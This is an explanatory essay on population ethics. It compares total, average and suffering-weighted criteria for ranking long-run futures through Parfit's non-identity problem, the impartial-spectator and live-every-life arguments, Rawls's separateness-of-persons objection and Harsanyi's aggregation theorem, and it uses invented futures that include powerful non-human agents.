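# Impartial criteria for the value of the long-run future: total, average and symmetric views in population ethics, with their contractualist, bargaining and freedom-based rivals

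## What it means to rank futures impartially

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will be born and how many people will ever live. Some of these choices are private, such as whether to have a child, and others are made by whole societies. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) mentions two societal choices: how to respond to climate change, which may leave the planet able to support fewer people, and how much effort to spend on lowering the risk of human extinction. Comparing the futures that could result requires a criterion, a rule that ranks possible outcomes as better or worse. Philosophers call such a rule an axiology, and a population axiology when the outcomes may differ in who exists and how many people there are.

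An impartial criterion ranks futures by how they go for everyone in them, whoever those people are. It gives no extra weight to the person doing the ranking, or to that person's family, country or century. Impartiality alone doesn't settle what makes a future go well for someone, how to combine many lives into one overall judgment, or whether "everyone" includes people who will exist only if a particular choice is made.

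### Better futures and right acts

Whether one future is better than another is a separate question from whether it would be wrong to bring about the worse one. Most people think it would be better if a rich person gave the fairly small sum that would save a distant child's life, but most also think that a rich person who keeps the money does nothing wrong. Derek Parfit, whose work shaped much of the field, reports in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) that the philosopher David Boonin has used this example to distinguish the two questions. Parfit also distinguishes them by stating his principles in pairs, one about when an outcome can be worse and one about when an act can be wrong, so that a reader may accept either without the other.

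Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks whether humanity's survival would be good, judged from no particular individual's point of view. He assumes that the answer has some bearing on what people ought to do. He does not assume consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes determines what people ought to do, so a promise or a right may still make it wrong to bring about a better future. He compares complete histories of the world that share the actual past and differ later. Schopenhauer's view that it would have been better if life had never appeared on earth does not affect this comparison, because every option contains the same past.

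### Welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, the idea of "good for" distinguishes welfare from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting may be good, but it is not good for the painting, and a gift to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Welfare can also be negative, as when someone is in terrible agony that will never end and their life is worse for them than no life at all. On a numerical scale, 0 represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and each number measures welfare over a whole life rather than at one moment.

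Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families. Hedonists identify welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain in experience, which Jeremy Bentham measured by intensity and duration. If they are right, a barely conscious oyster with some faint pleasure must, given a long enough life, do better than a human with eighty excellent years. Some hedonists accept this. John Stuart Mill instead held that certain pleasures have a higher quality that no amount of lower pleasure can match, though critics reply that this introduces a value other than pleasantness. Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more damaging case. It would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real, and many people would refuse to plug in. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure from life when they value activities for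 their own sake, so we should expect this reluctance if hedonism is true.

On the second kind of account, welfare consists in satisfied preferences. This deals easily with the machine, since a person who wants to write a novel and only seems to write one has not got what they wanted. Economists adopted the account for a different reason: choices can reveal preferences, while pleasures are hard to measure and harder to compare. But it is hard to say which preferences count. Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for itself every morning, which the addict can always satisfy easily and without harm. If satisfied desires simply add up, addiction improves the addict's life. One repair gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and another counts only the desires of a fully informed person. John Rawls imagined a brilliant, fully informed mathematician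 whose overriding wish is to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be her best life. A more basic objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that people want things because they think them good, so wanting them cannot be what makes them good.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, perhaps knowledge, friendship and autonomy, are good for people in themselves, whatever people's attitudes toward them. Critics find this elitist because it allows that something can benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. A hybrid account meets this objection by counting listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them. List theorists can also reply that even if something is good for people, it doesn't follow that anyone may force it on them.

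Much of this disagreement matters little if futures contain only human beings, because a good human life tends to include pleasure, satisfied wishes and friendship together. It matters more if futures also contain other kinds of minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that the same account of welfare applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, which would include animals and perhaps AI. As Mogensen notes, many philosophers think that a being matters morally in its own right only if it can have good or bad experiences, while others think that preferences without any consciousness may be enough. An agent that pursues goals but feels nothing would have no welfare on a hedonist account, but could have a great deal on a preference account.

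### From single lives to whole outcomes

Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare levels in it. That is much stronger than the claim that welfare matters. The economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, set out a proof that it follows from three assumptions about a ranking:

- The ranking can handle any possible pattern of welfare levels.
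- The comparison of two outcomes does not turn on how people fare in some other outcome.
- Two outcomes are equally good if each person is exactly as well off in one as in the other.

The last of these assumptions matters most. Suppose two futures differ only in that one contains a beautiful canyon that no one ever sees or benefits from. Every person fares equally well in both, so by assumption the two are equally good and the canyon adds no value. The other two assumptions extend this result to every other comparison.

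How objectionable welfarism is depends on how much counts as welfare. Blackorby and colleagues include liberty, autonomy, understanding and good relationships, so their version leaves out less. But anyone who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve it, even when the punishment benefits nobody, still has to reject welfarism. So does anyone who thinks people are responsible for how they use their opportunities, and who would therefore measure opportunities for welfare instead of welfare itself. Blackorby and colleagues reply to this second view that parents provide opportunities for their children but don't care about the opportunities themselves.

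Anonymity, the formal version of impartiality, is the condition that swapping people's welfare levels does not change the value of an outcome. An outcome where Ann has 2 and Ben has 6 is exactly as good as one where Ann has 6 and Ben has 2. The condition also applies to people living at different times. Welfare economists often discount later effects at a fixed yearly rate. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) worked out that at a rate of five per cent, a billion deaths five centuries from now count for less than a single death next year. He thought such a rate indefensible, because distance in time corresponds only roughly to things that do matter, such as how well one can predict an effect.

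The Pareto principle adds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Together the two conditions rank some outcomes that neither can rank alone. In the outcome (3, 7), Ann's welfare is 3 and Ben's is 7. The Pareto principle alone cannot rank this against (6, 2), because Ann does better in one and Ben in the other. But by anonymity, (6, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 6), and (3, 7) is better than (2, 6) for both people, so (3, 7) is better than (6, 2). The two conditions do not rank (5, 5) against (2, 9), and rules that treat Ann and Ben impartially can disagree about which is better. Adding up welfare favours (2, 9), by 11 to 10, while maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, favours (5, 5).

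Both rules require comparing welfare between people, but they need different comparisons. The sum rule only needs to compare gains and losses, and it favors moving from (5, 5) to (2, 9) because Ben gains more than Ann loses. If we add 100 to all of Ben's figures, his gain is still 4, so the rule ranks the two outcomes the same way even if nobody can tell whether Ann or Ben is better off. Maximin does need to know who is worse off. If welfare can't be compared between people at all, we face the impossibility theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who allowed only information about each individual's own preferences. Blackorby and colleagues explain that social choice theorists escape the theorem by letting welfare be comparable to some degree.

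When populations differ in size, the sum also needs a meaningful zero. Ten people at 5 have a total of 50, and twenty people at 2 have a total of 40. Adding 5 to every figure changes no gap between any two people, but it makes the totals 100 and 140 and so reverses their order. Blackorby and colleagues set zero at a neutral life, above which a life is worth living from the viewpoint of the person living it. Parfit doubted that comparisons between people could be precise, even in principle. He thought two people might not be exactly equally well off even if neither was worse off than the other.

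### Why choices about the far future change who exists

Ann and Ben exist in both of the outcomes compared above, but almost nobody in the far future would exist whichever outcome came about. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and Parfit argued that a person would never have existed if their parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later instead. A large policy changes the details of daily life, and therefore whom people marry and when they conceive. The effect spreads until, after a century or two, no one in the community would have been born if it had chosen a different policy. Parfit asked how many people alive today could claim that they would have existed even if railways and motor cars had never been invented.

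Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of choice. In Same People Choices, the same people will exist whatever we choose. Same Number Choices change who will exist but not how many, and Different Number Choices change both.

The non-identity problem is that many choices that seem to make the future worse are not worse for anyone in it. Parfit illustrates it with three women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment her child will die at forty instead of eighty. Refusing would plainly be wrong, because it would be much worse for her child. Sarah can have only children who would die at forty, after lives well worth living, and most people think it would not be wrong for her to have one. Clare will have a child who dies at forty if she conceives now, and a different child who lives to eighty if she waits two months. Most people think she ought to wait. But conceiving now is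 not worse for the child she would then have, since that child would otherwise never exist. Appealing to the child's rights doesn't explain why Clare should wait either, because she treats her child just as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong. The difference is that Clare could have had another child, who would have lived to eighty.

Parfit's Depletion case has the same structure on the scale of a society. A community uses up its resources instead of conserving them, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The people of those later centuries still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Read literally, the Pareto principle favours Depletion, which is better for some people now alive and worse for no one who ever lives. This is a good reason to apply the principle only to outcomes containing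 the same people, as Blackorby and colleagues do.

One response is to accept the result, based on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* entry calls the person-affecting intuition, that what is bad must be bad for someone. Other philosophers hold that there is still a reason against Depletion, but that it is weaker than if Depletion had been worse for particular people. Boonin grants that such choices can make things go much worse, but denies that they are wrong. Parfit held that the absence of a victim makes no moral difference. This seems the most natural verdict on Clare, but it still needs a principle to support it. In 1984 Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life. That covers Clare and some versions of Depletion, but does not apply when the choice changes how many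 people will live.

Parfit first presented this principle as impersonal, meaning that it makes no appeal to what is better or worse for particular people. By 2017 he thought this was a bad mistake. He had passed over a wider kind of person-affecting principle because it seemed to imply the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. He came to believe that such a principle solved the non-identity problem and helped to avoid that conclusion.

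### Three things called symmetry

Writers on these questions often call a view symmetric, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Anonymity is a symmetry between persons. A separate idea is symmetry between good and bad welfare, on which one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness. A criterion can have the first without the second, as a formula that Blackorby and colleagues discuss makes plain. In its simplest form it is

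value = (sum of positive welfare levels) − β × (sum of the sizes of negative welfare levels), with β greater than 1.

Suppose β is 2, one person has welfare 5 and another has −3. The plain sum is 2, so this outcome ranks above two neutral lives, but the weighted value is 5 − 6 = −1, which ranks it below them. Swapping the two people's welfare levels leaves the weighted value at −1, as anonymity requires.

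A ranking could also be symmetric between actual and possible people, counting the welfare of someone who might never exist in the same way as the welfare of someone who will exist anyway. Broome (2005) describes a common instinct against this. People count the joy a new child may bring her family and the demands she may make on scarce resources, but they treat the goodness of her own life as ethically neutral. Jan Narveson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people". Broome has argued that the instinct is false. The procreation asymmetry holds that there is reason not to create a bad life but no comparable reason to create a good one, so it treats good and bad differently for possible people.

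The main criteria differ over which of these symmetries they accept. The total view, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, accepts all of them. Someone who gives suffering extra weight can keep anonymity and still count possible people in full. Someone who thinks adding new lives is neutral can weigh happiness and suffering equally for people who will exist in any case. Bargaining theories are hard to reconcile even with anonymity, because they measure each party's gain from what that party would get without an agreement, which may differ greatly between parties.

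### Four imagined futures

Four invented cases make it easier to see where the criteria disagree. All four contain the same 10 billion humans and the same 1 billion powerful agents, whose abilities are far beyond human ones. Some of these agents may be much easier to benefit than humans. They might be digital minds of the sort Mogensen mentions, which some philosophers expect to make extremely large contributions, good or bad, to the value of the future. The figures give the lifetime welfare of each individual in a group.

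| Future | Each of 10 billion humans | Each of 1 billion powerful agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2 | 6 | none |
| Shared | 8 | 10 | none |
| Concentrated | 3 | 100 | none |
| Vast | 4 | 8 | 1,000 billion, each at 1 |

In Fallback, the humans and the powerful agents reach no agreement. In Shared, both groups benefit, while in Concentrated, nearly all the gains go to the powerful agents. Vast adds a trillion people who exist in none of the other futures and whose lives are only just worth living.

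The numbers are hypothetical. Using them requires welfare to be measurable and comparable between individuals, even between a human and a very different kind of mind. Parfit thought that even comparisons between two humans could not be this precise. Holding the 11 billion people fixed is another simplification, since real policies that differed this much would soon lead to different people being born. Nobody in the table has a life with welfare below zero, so a criterion that gives suffering double weight ranks these four futures exactly as the plain sum does.

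## The sympathetic observer and the total view

One traditional argument for adding up everyone's welfare begins with an imagined observer who knows how a choice will affect people, has no stake in it, and shares each person's joys and pains equally. If these joys and pains add up in the observer's mind, the observer will most approve of the outcome with the greatest net sum of welfare, which is the best outcome on the total view. But the first philosophers to describe such an observer did not use it to calculate a sum.

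### Hume, Smith and Sidgwick

David Hume wanted to explain how people who care mostly about their own concerns can agree in their moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, he conjectured that they set their own interests aside in imagination and consider how actions affect everyone, as a "judicious spectator" would. Rawls (1999) explains in *A Theory of Justice* that, on Hume's account, sympathy literally reproduces in the spectator the pleasures other people feel, and approval is a special pleasure that results. Hume thought sympathy was weak and often overridden by self-interest, but that only sympathy operates when people judge their institutions from a general point of view.

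This sounds close to utilitarianism, but Rawls argues that Hume was not strictly a utilitarian. Hume seems to have used "utility" to mean the general interests of society, and he assumed that everyone gains from law and government in the long run. He never mentioned some people's gains outweighing others' losses.

Adam Smith's impartial spectator is further from the total view, because this spectator judges people's feelings and conduct and has no need to add up a society's welfare. Smith counted a person's anger, gratitude or grief as fitting if an informed bystander could share it. When a thief robs someone, the bystander shares the victim's resentment, and the thief's enjoyment of the money does not offset it.

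Henry Sidgwick, writing in the nineteenth century, held that the right policy produces the greatest sum of happiness. His version of the impartial standpoint was "the point of view of the universe". He considered the average view and rejected it, and he preferred a more equal distribution only to break ties. Rawls finds hints in Sidgwick of the idea that the goods of different people make up the good of everyone just as the goods of successive moments make up one person's good.

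### How sympathy becomes a sum

The bare idea of an impartial spectator does not favour any particular ranking. Suppose we say that a society is right if an ideally rational, impartial and well-informed spectator would approve of it. As Rawls points out, someone who puts equal liberty first can accept this definition and add that the spectator would approve only of societies that protect equal liberty. To get classical utilitarianism, we have to say more about what produces the approval. Rawls reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

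1. The spectator has no interests at stake, knows the relevant facts and reasons well.
2. He imagines himself in each person's place in turn, and feels what that person feels.
3. He responds to everyone in the same way, whoever they are.
4. The feelings combine in his mind, where imagined pains cancel imagined pleasures, and the strength of his approval matches the net total.

The spectator arrives at a sum only in the final step, when he combines the feelings. Until then he has a list of them, and he could respond to it in many impartial ways. In the choice between (5, 5) and (2, 9) for Ann and Ben, one spectator could add the figures and prefer (2, 9), while another could use maximin and prefer (5, 5). A third could add the square roots of the figures, which gives more weight to gains for someone who has little, and he would also prefer (5, 5), by 4.47 to 4.41. All three know the same facts,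 feel the same sympathy and satisfy anonymity.

Hume's psychology, in which approval is reproduced pleasure, would fill this gap only if feelings from many people added up in one mind without changing one another. More pleasure in the world would then mean stronger approval. But a visitor to a hospital ward with one patient in agony and forty resting comfortably may not leave pleased on balance, even if the forty comforts add up to more than the agony. Telling the visitor to add more carefully would already assume that adding is correct.

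Rawls also notes that a perfectly sympathetic observer depends on other people to want things for themselves. If everyone votes for whatever everyone else wants, there is nothing to decide. The observer has to take people's desires as given, including ugly ones. If some people enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves, the observer shares their pleasure, so it goes into the total. Utilitarians reply that such desires usually do social damage, so discouraging them increases welfare overall. Rawls thinks the pleasure should not count at all.

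### Living every life in turn

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed assessing value to several people as if a single person had all their experiences. One imagines living through each life in turn and adds up the value. Rawls calls this the most explicit statement of the view he is criticising, though he adds that Lewis used it only to describe social value and had a different theory of right action.

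The best-known recent version is in MacAskill's *The Case for Longtermism*. He asks readers to imagine living every human life so far, in order of birth. These roughly hundred billion lives would last about four trillion years in total, with some 60 per cent of that time spent as a farmer and over 1 per cent suffering from malaria or smallpox. Readers then imagine living all future lives too, and ask what they would want people today to do. According to Prospect, his book *What We Owe the Future* opens with the same thought experiment. The essay uses it to argue that future people count, and never calculates a sum. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), however, MacAskill describes it as an important argument for a broadly utilitarian ranking, on which the best outcome is the one that would be best for you if you had to live every life in it.

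This test prevents favouritism very effectively, since someone who harms another person will have to live that person's life as well. Two further assumptions are needed to reach the total view. The first is that the goodness of a very long life is the sum of the goodness of its parts, regardless of their order or how unevenly the good parts are spread. The second is that adding lives worth living always makes the whole sequence better. Someone who cared about the average quality of their time would reject the second. In Vast, the future with a trillion newcomers at welfare 1, almost 99 per cent of the lives in the sequence would be barely worth living. Asking whether that is better for the person living the sequence than a shorter run of excellent lives is much the same as asking whether a long-lived oyster could have a better life than a human with eighty excellent years.

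R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, argued from the logic of moral language that we should add up people's preferences. He held that if I judge that someone ought to do something, I must accept the same judgment for every similar case, including cases where I am in another person's position. He thought that to know fully what it would be like to be in your position, with your preferences, I must want them satisfied as strongly as you do, for the case where I am in that position. I then weigh these wants against one another as I weigh conflicting wants of my own. Suppose my desire to hold a loud party has strength 6, while my two neighbours' desires for quiet have strengths 4 and 3. Once I have fully imagined being each of them, my desires add up to 6 for the party and 7 against, so I should judge that it ought not to happen.

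Hare's method adds up preferences, so it leads to a sum of welfare only if welfare consists in satisfied preferences. It also treats conflicts between people like conflicts within one person. Hare (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, finds it mysterious that critics who appeal to equal concern object to this. Giving equal weight to equal interests, he writes, "leads straight to Bentham's formula". This is true if gains of the same size are always equal interests. But a critic may give more weight to gains for people who are badly off and still show equal concern by applying that rule to everyone.

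### The total view and the four futures

In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen states the total view as a formula:

V(O) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Here O is an outcome, n is the number of people who exist in it, and each u is one person's welfare. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article on the main views, writes the same total as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. A hundred people at welfare 10 and two hundred at welfare 5 both have a total of 1,000, so they are equally good outcomes on the total view.

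We can therefore improve the world either by making people better off or by creating more people whose lives are worth living. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, defends counting these alike by comparing an unborn person to someone whose welfare is 0. He thinks that if no one else is affected, raising an existing person from 0 to 10 is equivalent to creating a new person at 10. People who think that adding happy people is neutral reject this equivalence.

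Ng thinks people now alive may be partial to their own interests, as individuals are in ordinary life, and he does not expect them to sacrifice themselves whenever this would increase the total. But when a choice affects only people in the far future, no one has a reason to be partial, and he thinks we should choose the greatest total.

The total view scores the four imagined futures as follows, in billions of units of welfare:

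| Future | Humans | Powerful agents | Newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast | 40 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,048 |
| Concentrated | 30 | 100 | 0 | 130 |
| Shared | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Fallback | 20 | 6 | 0 | 26 |

Concentrated ranks above Shared because the agents' extra 90 outweighs the humans' loss of 50, even though ten times as many individuals lose as gain. This ranking holds as long as each agent's welfare in Concentrated is above 60. An observer who added the square roots of individuals' welfare would reverse it, scoring Shared about 31 and Concentrated about 27, but would still put Vast far ahead, at about 1,023. Giving some extra weight to the worse off changes how a fixed population should divide its welfare, but does much less to offset a trillion extra people.

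The score for Vast is sensitive to where we set the zero. Without its newcomers, Vast would score only 48. Suppose we have set the zero slightly too low, so that every figure in the table of lifetime welfare should be 0.95 lower. The newcomers' lives would still be worth living, at 0.05 each, but the total for Vast would fall to about 88, while Concentrated would score about 120. Moving the zero cannot change the order of the other three futures, because they contain the same number of individuals.

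### Dividing fixed resources

Someone who accepts the total view should put each unit of a fixed stock of resources wherever it adds the most welfare, whoever receives it. Rawls compares this decision to an entrepreneur's choice to invest in the most profitable product. Among humans, this often favours sharing, because extra money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Ng regards income equality as a way to promote total welfare, and suspects that people who also want equality of welfare are discounting the gains of the well-off twice.

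The same reasoning favours inequality if some individuals are much better than others at turning resources into welfare. Suppose one unit of resources gives a human 1 unit of welfare and a powerful agent 5. The unit should go to the agent, and so should the next one, until the agent gets no more from a further unit than a human would. The formula includes no minimum share for anyone, so if the agent never reaches that point, we should also move resources from humans to the agent.

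The same resources can also support different numbers of people. If they can support 10 people at welfare 8, 20 at 5 or 40 at 2, the totals are 80, 100 and 80, so the total view favours 20 people. In general, doubling the population is an improvement on this view if it cuts average welfare by less than half. Rawls objects that the view implies the population should keep growing however low the average gets, as long as the average falls slowly enough. This is one route to the Repugnant Conclusion. But the total view doesn't always favour more people, and *Population Ethics* treats it as an open empirical question whether the Earth's population is already above the best size.

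On the total view, a society that can also choose which kinds of minds to create should find the kind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and make as many of them as possible. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He argues that with digital minds, a future civilisation could search for an unusually efficient design and then copy it exactly at an enormous scale. He thinks almost every existing view based only on welfare levels, including the average view, leads to the same result.

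### The separateness of persons

Rawls's main objection is to the move from one person to many. It can be rational for someone to accept a painful treatment now to avoid greater pain later, because the same person bears the burden and gets the benefit. Classical utilitarians extend this principle to society, he argues, by using the sympathetic spectator to fuse everyone's desires into a single system. But when Ann bears a burden so that Ben can have a larger benefit, nobody compensates Ann. Rawls therefore argues that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" and mistakes impersonality for impartiality.

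J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, had already asked: if it is rational for me to go to the dentist to prevent a toothache, why shouldn't I choose a similar pain for Jones when that is the only way to spare Robinson an equal toothache? This states the disagreement clearly but does not resolve it, because Rawls's point is that Jones gets nothing in return.

Sidgwick thought we can ask why anyone should care about their own future feelings just as well as we can ask why they should care about other people's. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit similarly asks what it involves for me to have my life and you to have yours. If the unity of a life consists only in things like memories and continuing plans, which come in degrees, then prudence and benevolence may be less different than they seem. But this need not support the total view. Someone persuaded by it might instead become more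 reluctant to make a young man suffer for the comfort of his old age, because they see the young man and his older self as almost like two people.

Utilitarians can also explain why we feel so strongly that a society must not sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many. Societies do better when people treat rights as nearly unbreakable, so even a utilitarian should want people to have that feeling. Rawls grants that this is consistent, but says it makes our convictions about justice a "socially useful illusion". Ng endorses the general approach, and thinks critics of utilitarianism often treat things such as moral rules as valuable in themselves when they are valuable for their effects. The explanation works well for real societies, where violating rights causes fear and mistrust, but less well for the comparison between Concentrated and Shared, because the welfare figures already include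 any such effects.

A utilitarian can also argue without the observer. John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk. Ng starts from the fact that people cannot feel very small differences in welfare, and adds a condition: one outcome is better than another if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. Suppose a change gives Ann a gain she can just notice and Ben a loss slightly too small for him to notice. Ann prefers the change and Ben is indifferent, so it is an improvement. The same holds with their roles reversed, so a just noticeable gain to Ann counts the same as one to Ben, which leads to an unweighted sum. This argument does not treat two people as one. But Ng's condition applies however badly off Ben is, and repeated changes of this kind can leave him with a large loss, so someone who gives priority to the badly off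 has good reason to reject it.

The separateness of persons is therefore a stronger objection to the argument from the sympathetic observer than to the total view. Any criterion that ranks outcomes in which some people gain and others lose will sometimes favour an uncompensated loss. If we move from Concentrated to Shared, for example, every powerful agent loses 90 and gets nothing in return. The objection gives a reason not to assume that losses and gains balance between people as they do within one life, but it does not show how they should balance.

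### Would the observer want variety or a floor?

Even someone who was going to live every life might not want the greatest sum of wellbeing. MacAskill asks whether a person with an extraordinarily long life would choose to relive the best experience endlessly or to have a wide variety of wonderful experiences. He thinks most people would choose variety, even if guaranteed never to feel bored. If so, the living-every-life test gives us some reason to value variety between lives as well.

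This conflicts with two principles that most views accept. MacAskill imagines a world of very different excellent lives, and another in which the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in the first. Raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best life would be an improvement by the Pareto principle. The improved world would have the same welfare levels as the world of copies, so the two would be equally good by a form of anonymity that applies even when the worlds contain different people. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

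MacAskill responds by dropping the assumption that only welfare levels matter. On his Saturation View, each further experience of a very similar kind eventually adds less value, and there is a limit to the value any one kind can contribute. As a simple illustration, let the value from each kind be x ÷ (x + 10), where x is the total welfare of that kind. Then 100 units of welfare in one kind have a value of about 0.9, while the same 100 units spread evenly over ten kinds have a value of 5. MacAskill presents the theory as a draft, says he chose some of its structure to avoid unwanted conclusions, and admits that its implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

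The case for variety depends largely on whether the person living every life remembers the earlier ones. If she forgets each life when it ends, the thousandth copy of the best life is as fresh to her as the first. She may still prefer variety when she considers the whole sequence in advance, but it won't make any of the individual lives better. MacAskill considers whether we value variety only because it helps people explore and learn, or because we are unsure which lives are best. He thinks some of the preference remains after we allow for both. This seems plausible for a person planning one continuous life, but less clear for separate people who will never know whether they have copies.

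A minimum standard for the worst lives has a similar appeal. Someone planning to live every life might refuse to go through decades of agony for any number of pleasant afternoons. Rawls discusses a variant, which he credits to Thomas Nagel, in which a person will split into all the members of a society instead of living their lives in turn. Each successor keeps only its own experiences and memories. The person isn't gambling, since they will become everyone, but no successor enjoys what another has. Rawls thinks it is unclear what the person would choose, because loving many people equally does not settle what to do when their claims conflict. But he thinks the maximum sum is no longer the natural choice, and that principles protecting each person's liberties and prospects are more plausible.

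In Concentrated, someone who lives every life in turn has 10 billion mediocre lives and then a billion superb ones. Someone who splits leaves 10 billion successors at welfare 3 who never share in the superb lives. That person could reasonably prefer Shared, where every successor has at least 8. Vast is harder to judge by either method. Its trillion newcomers would fall below any welfare floor above 1, but they would not exist in the other futures, so the person about to split would also have to decide how many successors to have.

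## Arguments from risk for adding up welfare

An observer who shares everyone's joys and pains may still have no reason to add them up. The economist John Harsanyi instead argued for adding up welfare from principles about how we should rank gambles. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he proved what economists now call the aggregation theorem. Roughly, anyone who accepts the standard theory of choice under risk, and who thinks a gamble is better if it is better for everyone, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Two years earlier, he had sketched a different argument, about someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society.

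### Expected utility

We usually choose between prospects, which give various outcomes some chance of happening, and not between outcomes themselves. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to rank prospects. It rests on four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
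- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both leaves the mixture with A better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

If a ranking satisfies these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected utility. To find a prospect's expected utility, we multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add the results.

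Utilities are assigned by comparing outcomes with gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give an example in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose bananas are best for Ann and coconuts are worst, with utilities of 1 and 0. If an apple is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a 40 per cent chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is with a temperature scale, but once we have made it, the axioms determine every other utility.

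### The theorem and why it holds

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- For each individual, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for that individual satisfies the axioms.
- The overall ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last premise is the Pareto principle applied to prospects. From these premises Harsanyi derived

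overall value = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where each U is one individual's expected utility and each a is a positive weight. He wrote about people's preferences. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in writing about what is good for people instead, which suits a ranking of futures better.

Their proof for two people needs little mathematics. Suppose Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6 and Ben's for a strawberry is 0.5, and that for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. On the scale of overall value, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. Suppose also that a banana for Ann with a coconut for Ben scores 0.4, and the reverse scores 0.6. We want the score for giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry. Consider two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

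| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Apple for Ann, strawberry for Ben | Coconuts for both |
| Apart | Apple for Ann, coconut for Ben | Coconut for Ann, strawberry for Ben |

1. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both prospects, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Together and Apart are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the Pareto principle equally good overall.
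2. The score for Together is half the score we want, because two coconuts score 0.
3. If Apart lands heads, Ann gets an apple, which is as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of a banana, while Ben gets a coconut regardless. By the Pareto principle this outcome scores 60 per cent of 0.4, or 0.24. Similar reasoning about Ben gives 50 per cent of 0.6, or 0.30, for tails.
4. Apart therefore scores half of 0.54. Since Together is equally good, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Ben must score 0.54.

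That is 0.4 times Ann's utility plus 0.6 times Ben's. The argument depends mostly on step 1, where we assume that it makes no difference whether two people's good luck coincides. We can then value what each person gets separately and add up the values.

The Pareto principle for prospects is less secure when people disagree about the facts. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe a project that gives one person 20 units of utility and takes 10 from the other, where an unknown fact determines who gains. Each thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of being the one who gains, so each expects to gain 8 units. They agree on the project for incompatible reasons, which is a poor basis for calling it better. To keep the theorem, we should assess everyone's prospects with the same probabilities.

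### From weighted sums to equal weights

The theorem allows any positive weights, including weights that favour one person over another. Because the unit of each utility scale is arbitrary, we can always rescale the utilities so that the weights disappear from the formula. If we multiply all Ann's utilities by 0.4 and all Ben's by 0.6, for example, overall value becomes a plain sum of the rescaled utilities. But rescaling doesn't make the ranking impartial. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi acknowledged this gap in 1955 and later proposed to close it by choosing scales that make the weights equal, though none of his premises justifies that choice.

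A better way to get equal weights is to add anonymity. If one unit of utility is the same amount of welfare for Ann as for Ben, anonymity implies that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, so the weights must be equal. But this relies on a comparison of welfare between people, which the theorem doesn't provide. Broome thinks we make that comparison by judging whose benefit counts for more, because that judgment determines which benefit is greater. Nebel quotes this view but disagrees with it. If Broome is right, equal weights are easy to get but rule out little, since someone who favoured Ann could call her benefits larger.

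Among the four imagined futures, the plain sum ranks Concentrated above Shared, but a weighted sum reverses this if it gives a human's welfare more than 1.8 (90 ÷ 50) times the weight of an agent's. Finding a common unit of welfare is also harder for a human and a very different kind of mind than for Ann and Ben.

### Does utility measure welfare?

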